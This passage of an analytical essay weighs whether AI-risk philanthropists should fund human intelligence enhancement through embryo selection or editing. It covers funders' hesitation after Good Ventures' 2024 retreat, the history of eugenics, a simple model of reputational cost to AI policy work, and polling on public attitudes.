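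The worry counts more heavily against creating such people than against hiring them. A donor who hires a mathematician moves an existing person into a job the donor has chosen, and if the mathematician would otherwise have joined an AI company, the hire also slows that company a little. The donor can also look for people who have shown that they take the danger seriously, as Tsimerman did by writing a paper on the ways AI could kill everyone. Enhancement increases the supply of exceptional people for every employer, including AI companies.

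Recruitment would also give a donor evidence about enhancement. If theorists at the new institutes make headway on problems that stopped earlier researchers, that would suggest living people can do more than Benson-Tilsen believes. If they fail, the cause could still be a lack of ways to test ideas. Waiting two or three years for the first results would matter little if a $10 million enhancement grant saves about five weeks no matter when the donor makes it. The delay would matter more if one experiment is holding up everything else and nobody else will fund it.

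## Why AI-safety funders have hesitated

A donor who pays for research on making children more intelligent will probably have to defend that decision in the press, which a donor who hires a mathematician rarely has to do. Many AI-risk donors also pay people to persuade governments to regulate AI, and an enhancement grant could weaken that work by making officials trust those people less. Some advocates think fear of this keeps the largest donors away, but the public record supports only part of that explanation.

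### What the largest donor has said

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which together received less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and would not by default expand into new causes in the near term. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes.

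In *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander Berger (2024) gave research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration as one example of work the foundation would not fund. A reader listed others, including the welfare of wild animals and insects, and gene editing. The list mostly concerned animals, and the reader added that they did not know about gene editing for humans.

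Neither announcement mentions intelligence enhancement. The most direct claim about it comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. He wrote that no intelligence enhancement work could get Open Philanthropy's money, and included it in a long list of people and projects he thought the funder had shut out. He warned that parts of his account were speculative. Lightcone had lost most of its own support from Open Philanthropy. However, another observer has claimed that Open Philanthropy already funded a lot of research towards iterated embryo selection, one approach to intelligence enhancement.

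The rule against new causes would have excluded enhancement regardless of Moskovitz's opinion of it, because no large AI-risk donor was then treating it as a cause. The rule cannot explain funders' hesitation before 2024. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds, right-of-centre work on AI policy, and some smaller areas such as futurism, case by case. He did not mention enhancement, though "futurism" is vague enough to include it.

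Moskovitz gave fuller reasons in the replies to Berger's post. He said that each additional area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He was already anxious that politicians might retaliate for his election spending that year. When readers summarised his reasons as fear of bad publicity, he objected that this was too narrow. He also felt responsible for the effects of his funding. He no longer wanted to see someone he loathed given a stage, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He had tried judging grants one at a time, but his first impressions had not predicted which ones he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decision to its staff.

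He maintained that the areas he was leaving were generally valuable, so a better estimate of enhancement's basis points per dollar would not have answered his concerns. An enhancement grant would take a lot of his attention, would probably pay for events with speakers he disliked, and would need defending for years. But he did not discuss enhancement, so this is an inference from his general reasons.

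### Reasons that other people infer

In early 2025, Benson-Tilsen told donors on Manifund that his project had no other funding, adding "0 explanations given". If funders had turned him down, they apparently hadn't told him why, so others have had to guess at their reasons.

Funders may have hesitated because the science looks weak. *nicholaskross's quick takes* asked whether any effective altruist group was funding enhancement for adults. One commenter quoted a proposal to edit genes in the brain, whose supporters stressed that none of the experts they had consulted could identify a step that definitely would not work. The commenter took this as a polite way of saying that the experts thought it probably would not work, and suggested this was why nobody had funded it. Another commenter suspected a general scepticism about genetic interventions. For a funder who expects AGI soon, the 20 years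 that children take to grow up would also be reason enough to decline. Either reason would lead funders to refuse, just as fear of bad press would.

Another guess is that Good Ventures avoided anything associated with the American right. People connected with affected groups said so in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the 2024 decision. Habryka had made this claim strongly, and someone whom others took to be a senior figure replied only, "This is false." One participant thought Good Ventures and the people who wanted its money plausibly had an honest disagreement about enhancement. Another thought the real problem was "human biodiversity", a term some writers use for the claim that races differ genetically in intelligence. This participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian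 origins, and in 2021 a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union.

Those two grants show that conservative associations did not always disqualify an applicant, though both predate the 2024 decision. The narrower explanation is more discouraging for advocates of enhancement, because they can avoid party politics but can hardly avoid the subject of genes and intelligence, which attracts people with racist views.

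Fear of AI does not make every funder hesitate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly announced Jaan Tallinn's enhancement round and gave AI as a reason for it. Tallinn may worry less than other funders about the associations, expect AGI later, or have more patience for defending unusual grants. He has not published a comparison that would show which of these explains his decision.

### Whether parental choice can be eugenics

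Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children or which children are born. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and the United States Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people, then murdered disabled patients and, in the Holocaust, millions of Jews and others it considered inferior. Sweden kept its sterilisation laws until the 1970s.

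Supporters of embryo selection answer that governments committed these crimes, whereas no one forces parents to screen an embryo. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who studies genes and behaviour, does not think this settles the matter. He calls the sale of embryo rankings "corporate eugenics", which implies that the problem is ranking possible people by their genes, whoever does it. Jonathan Anomaly, now at the screening company Herasight, defended the word. According to Mother Jones, he worried in his 2018 paper *Defending Eugenics* that successful, educated women were having too few children, with "bad effects on the gene pool" over time.

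Anomaly's argument weakens the usual defence because it is about the population. Someone who wants educated women to have more children has an opinion about the gene pool, even if he would never force anybody, while a couple who want a healthy child do not. A government can also pursue such an aim without coercion. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease. The Israeli geneticist Raphael Falk wrote in 2010 that Zionists had seen eugenics as part of their mission to restore the Jewish people.

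Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents would use editing reluctantly, under pressure. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination might find it abhorrent to change a future child's skin colour, yet feel that a responsible parent had to because of prejudice, even if nobody forced them.

Benson-Tilsen replies in an essay, *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*. On Manifund, he describes it as reflections on how a society can approach reprogenetics with "robustly good intentions" that affirm liberty, plurality and diversity. On this view, a programme is eugenic when somebody imposes one idea of a good person on everyone else. Parents who choose for many different reasons would produce more variety.

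His answer works better for parents than for AI-risk donors. A donor who pays for enhancement to solve alignment does have an aim for the population, because she wants it to include thousands of exceptionally able people. She isn't trying to prevent anyone's birth or rank groups, and she may want every family to have access. Those are large moral differences from the sterilisation laws, but a journalist would notice that "it is only parental choice" doesn't fully describe what she is paying for.

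The temptation to attach conditions also appears early. A sympathetic commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, wanted the technology to be as open and available as possible, but also proposed a "soft requirement" of moral improvement for people who used subsidised treatment. The commenter admitted that it was hard to say who should define moral improvement. When a funder or a state rewards parents for choosing a particular kind of child, whether this is free choice or eugenics depends on the size of the reward.

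### The episodes funders remember

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who with Carl Shulman had estimated the gains from embryo selection, published an apology for an email he sent to a mailing list as a student in 1996. The email asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom repudiated it, and wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word but did favour letting IVF patients use genetic screening. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom later reported that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

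The controversy over Nick Bostrom's email did not involve a grant for enhancement, but it shows how quickly the subject of intelligence and genes can link a respected AI-risk researcher with racism. It also shows that an apology that defends genetic screening keeps the subject in the news. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but the institute attributed the closure to a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that began before the email came to light.

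In June 2024 the Guardian reported that Manifest, a conference on prediction markets held at Lighthaven, had hosted speakers with links to eugenics or race science, including Anomaly and Richard Hanania, a political writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, publicly defended the choice of guests. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a participant speaking for the conference and its sister organisations said that Open Philanthropy had never funded any of them, and guessed that the conference's choice of speakers had come to seem too great a reputational risk.

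Readers of Berger's post connected the Manifest dispute with the Good Ventures decision, which came the same month. Moskovitz said that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, made room for extreme views by habitually judging ideas separately from the people who hold them. He cited a forum post from the previous week as a stark example without naming it. One reader answered that it was unfair to blame rationalists for Hanania, since Manifest was no more their event than effective altruism's. This exchange is the best evidence that racism at the edges of the movement influenced Moskovitz, but nothing in it suggests that he was thinking about enhancement research.

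A year later, enhancement was the main subject of the Berkeley Genomics Project's summit, also held at Lighthaven. Undark reported that several participants had seen Cremieux Recueil there, a blogger whom the magazine describes as a race science enthusiast. The organisers had told participants that they could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it or who had come. This rule is common at meetings about sensitive subjects and lets scientists speak freely, but it also meant that Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny that Recueil had attended.

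The article gave the organisers' account of the meeting's purpose and included the Harvard geneticist George Church, who spoke by video. But it also reported that Max Berry had put on a slide, in large letters, his view that embryo editing makes sense only for enhancement. Mother Jones later connected Benson-Tilsen's plan with what it called superbabies and with the billionaires who finance AI, and introduced his former employer, MIRI, as "Peter Thiel–funded". This shows donors that reporters may identify an organisation by one of its backers long after the grant, whatever it was for.

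Responses to enhancement posts on the Effective Altruism Forum have been more mixed than hostile. Huw objected that the subject drives people away, while other replies were sympathetic or raised technical doubts. On Manifund, Kennedy made a donation and expressed several ethical reservations in comments. These people chose to read about enhancement, so a donor can learn little from their reactions about how a legislator's staff would react.

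### When bad publicity outweighs the grant

The cost to a funder's policy work can go into the same calculation as the benefit. Let x be the basis points of risk that an enhancement grant removes, and a the basis points that the same money would remove in alignment research. Let Y be the basis points that the funder's policy work would otherwise remove, and c the fraction of that effect that it loses because of the grant. The enhancement grant is the better choice when

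x − a > c × Y,

so it stops paying when c reaches (x − a) ÷ Y.

The median expert's dates for AGI imply that a $10 million enhancement grant would remove 0.4 basis points of AI risk. At the funder's bar of $100 million per basis point, an alignment grant of the same size removes 0.1. Suppose the funder also runs a $400 million policy programme that removes 20 basis points in total. Its average cost of $20 million per basis point is below the bar because its first grants removed more risk per dollar than its next one will.

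| Share of the policy programme's effect lost | Cost in basis points | Gain from the enhancement grant over an alignment grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.5% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The grant is no longer worthwhile if the policy work loses 1.5 per cent of its effect. The expected loss from a temporary scandal is proportional to how likely it is and how long it lasts. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that halves the policy work's effect for one year out of five, the expected loss is 1 per cent, and the grant is still narrowly worthwhile. At a one-in-five chance, the expected loss is 2 per cent, which is enough to make the grant a net loss.

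More pessimism about AI does not strengthen the case for the enhancement grant. If AGI were certain to be ruinous, rather than having a one-in-five chance of being so, x would be five times as large, but so would a and Y, and the break-even loss would still be 1.5 per cent. Later dates for AGI do strengthen the case, because they raise x much more than they raise the value of policy work in the next few years. If the risk around the time the plan finishes is a tenth as large, x falls to 0.04, and the alignment grant is better even before counting the effect of publicity.

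Small grants have the worst balance of benefit and harm, because critics care more about a funder's connection to enhancement than about the amount given. If any enhancement grant reduces the policy programme's effect by 1 per cent, a funder has to give about $6.7 million before the benefit makes up for the damage. A $100,000 grant would do about 67 times as much harm as good. A grant that small may escape notice, but a 1 in 100 chance of a story that reduces the programme's effect by 1.5 per cent is enough to cancel its benefit. A cautious large funder therefore has reason to give a lot or nothing, contrary to the usual advice to start with a small trial grant.

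Nobody has measured c, and Habryka's argument to Moskovitz in the replies to Berger's post implies that it could be negative. Habryka said that work on strange and neglected questions had drawn donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, into AI safety, along with many of the field's most capable researchers. He argued that dropping that work would lose Good Ventures more support than it protected. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would have stayed away otherwise, and thought that a less eccentric movement might have built a much larger coalition. Both could be right, since enhancement might attract mathematicians and technology investors while repelling civil servants. A funder that works mainly on legislation depends more on the civil servants.

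### Whether funders overestimate the backlash

Most people distinguish sharply between preventing disease and raising intelligence. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19 per cent thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. In Pew's 2020 survey of 20 countries, a median of 14 per cent thought changing a baby's genes to raise intelligence was appropriate, and 82 per cent called it a misuse of technology. India was an exception, with a majority in favour.

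Embryo selection seems to meet less resistance than gene editing, at least when people think about their own families. Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed more than 6,800 Americans for a 2023 paper in Science. They asked people to imagine that they were already using IVF and could improve their child's chance of attending a leading college, safely and at no cost. About 38 per cent said they would be more likely than not to screen embryos for this, and 28 per cent would use gene editing, compared with 68 per cent who would use a course to prepare the child for the entrance exam.

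People may do for their own child something that they would call inappropriate in general, as parents do with expensive private tutors, so survey questions about personal choices and about general acceptability measure different things. A donor's critics will usually speak in general terms. The surveys also ask about parents, not about a philanthropist who wants to raise a generation of geniuses to control AI, which could sound more admirable or more alarming.

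Advocates tend to quote the most favorable figures, as Berry and Armstrong both did with Pew's result on treating serious disease. The Dutch review of opinion studies, which Undark describes, found that researchers often asked people for their views on a use of gene editing but not about the values behind those views. Respondents who approve of editing for a "serious" disease may disagree about which diseases are serious.

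There is better evidence that funders misjudge which subjects will cause trouble. One reader of Berger's post observed that nearly all of effective altruism's bad press in the previous year concerned the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's campaign about AI extinction, and that Good Ventures had kept funding the AI work. Another pointed to research on wild animals, which sounded absurd when effective altruists first proposed it. The best-known organisation in that field now looks to outsiders like an ordinary scientific institute.

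Moskovitz replied that there would still be plenty of bad press, and that he was of the "less is less" school. For a donor whose policy work is already controversial, another controversy could matter less, because people who dislike her have made up their minds, or more, because it confirms their suspicions. The wild-animal example is only partly reassuring. Researchers could make that subject ordinary just by doing careful work, because nobody had committed mass murder in the name of insect welfare.

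The surveys therefore suggest that funders are right to expect disapproval of enhancement for intelligence, but they don't show that the disapproval would spread to AI policy. Voters rarely know who pays for a policy institute. Journalists, opposing lobbyists and officials do know, but no published survey covers them. A funder could ask a few dozen legislative staff whether a donor's support for embryo research would change how they treated advice on AI. This would cost a few thousand dollars, and even a rough answer would reduce the largest uncertainty in the model.

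### Separate donors

One remedy is for another funder to pay, as Moskovitz recommended for the areas he left. This worked in part for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that lost money for its studies of invertebrates. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another foundation, the Navigation Fund, committed to supporting the insect work through 2026, while other projects had no secure funding. Tallinn's funding round plays a similar role for enhancement.

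Adding an intermediary is not enough to separate a donor from the resulting grants in critics' eyes. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent group that would make its own grants, so that he could tell critics the choices were not his. His advisers told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this. Critics had already linked him to Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, because in 2019 Good Ventures had paid for unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public clarification changed little. The presence of another major donor, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, did not protect him either, because outsiders treated the two men as followers of the same philosophy.

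Habryka concluded that a large new donor should not work through Open Philanthropy, because its staff would still consider Moskovitz's reputation when advising someone else. Another participant was more hopeful, comparing Open Philanthropy to think tanks that began with one backer and became independent as they found others. Habryka's view is safer for enhancement funding. A donor who wants to protect AI policy work should use different staff and a different organisation, and avoid funding the same conferences.

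Even if a donor's enhancement funding is completely separate from AI policy work, part of any harm it does falls on other people. Suppose all donors' AI policy work would together reduce risk by 60 basis points. A new donor with no policy programme loses nothing herself, but if her grant makes officials more suspicious of the whole movement, a 0.5 per cent loss in the effect of that policy work would cancel the grant's benefit. She may reasonably decide to go ahead, since other donors have no veto over her money. She should at least ask the policy groups what they expect, though no donor is currently obliged to. Tallinn's case is more complicated because he also funds AI policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has separate recommenders for its enhancement round, but his name is still attached to both kinds of funding.

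### Aiming at disease first, and saying so

Aiming at disease first would follow public opinion, and it would still be worthwhile if AI arrives too soon for enhanced people to matter. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the company Preventive, described to Undark a sequence in which doctors would begin with couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease, and might later include couples with only some affected embryos. She could also imagine people later arguing for enhancing intelligence, though she did not say she supported it.

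A disease programme funded because of AI risk is a cover story unless the funder would also support it for the patients' sake. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy institute, argued in 2018 that even calling embryo editing "prevention" is misleading, because an embryo is a possible person, not a patient, and the parents could adopt, use a donor or screen their embryos instead.

Concealment also looks bad in the model. Suppose an open enhancement grant reduces the policy programme's effect by 1 per cent, while a hidden aim that a journalist exposes reduces it by 5 per cent. Hiding the aim does less expected damage only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. The chance is probably much higher, because the advocates have published their reasons for years and people who attend their meetings talk to the press. The loss from exposure might also exceed 5 per cent, because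 policy staff ask officials to believe warnings about a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate, and evidence that their donor misleads the public about other matters would make officials less willing to believe them.

Benson-Tilsen has openly explained his motive to Undark and Mother Jones. His Manifund page also gives the project's ultimate aim as decreasing existential risk, but the mission statement there, copied from the project's website, mentions only safe, accessible and powerful genetic engineering for humanity. A critic could easily present these as one message for donors and another for the public. Stating both reasons on both pages would be easy.

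### Open debate

Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, argues for more than disclosure. He says an enhancement project that neglects to think through the technology with scientists, regulators, interest groups and the public could rightly be considered a "defection against society". He expects such a project to lose talent, money and legal freedom, and probably to fail. In an online discussion, he also said he would be eager to have someone explain concerns about racism at his conference, if he could find a version that suited the programme.

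He also thinks the social questions will be hard to investigate productively until the technology is closer and its risks are clearer. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, described the same difficulty to Undark as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can still control it but don't know what to control, and by the time they know, it may have spread too far to control. Vijlbrief hopes for a period in between, and thinks germline editing may soon reach it.

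Open debate would demand more of a donor like Moskovitz than a quiet grant would, because the donor would have to give reasons, answer replies and accept association with whoever joins in. Moskovitz told his critics that he would rather explain less, because people used every additional detail to attack him. Such donors could fund the debate without funding the technology, for example through a grant to an established bioethics institute for public meetings on enhancement, with opponents helping to choose the questions. That would carry far less risk than a grant to Benson-Tilsen. It would also do less to speed up the first births, and could slow them if the public decided against the technology. Benson-Tilsen accepts that development plausibly should go more slowly if society is against it.

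### Objections that do not depend on publicity

A donor can separate the moral question from the reputational one by asking whether she would still refuse if nobody could find out. If she worries only about bad publicity, a separate donor, better timing or a larger grant can solve the problem. If she thinks the grant itself is wrong, none of these would make it right, and she should not treat the wrong as a small amount to subtract from the benefit.

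Several objections would remain even under perfect secrecy. In May 2025 the leaders of three gene-therapy societies warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. Hurlbut argues that society, rather than individual customers, must decide on changes passed to all later generations. Vijlbrief thinks many people do not want to live in a world that tries to remove every imperfection. A child also cannot consent to the risk of an editing error, though no child consents to being conceived naturally either.

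One objection applies especially to AI-risk money, because a donor who wants alignment researchers wants the children partly for their usefulness to others, while parents who choose a healthy embryo do it for a child they mean to raise. Commenting on Manifund, Kennedy suspected that it might be unethical to control a child's personality closely for such instrumental reasons, though he thought it would be good to check that the child was not unusually cruel or domineering. He was also unsure how to think about choosing the traits of the unborn in general, and said that some people he took seriously feared a dystopia.

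Advocates can reply that people have children for mixed reasons, including the hope of help in old age, and that ability benefits the child whatever career she chooses. This is persuasive, but less so if parents or funders raise enhanced children expecting them to save the world. A grant could forbid that pressure and pay for long-term medical care, but the money for that care would have to last for decades after the grant ended.

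Kennedy donated despite his doubts, partly because he thought the Berkeley Genomics Project's founders were unusually likely to stop if they found good enough arguments that the work was wrong or would fail. A donor with similar doubts could ask the founders to write down in advance which findings would make them stop.
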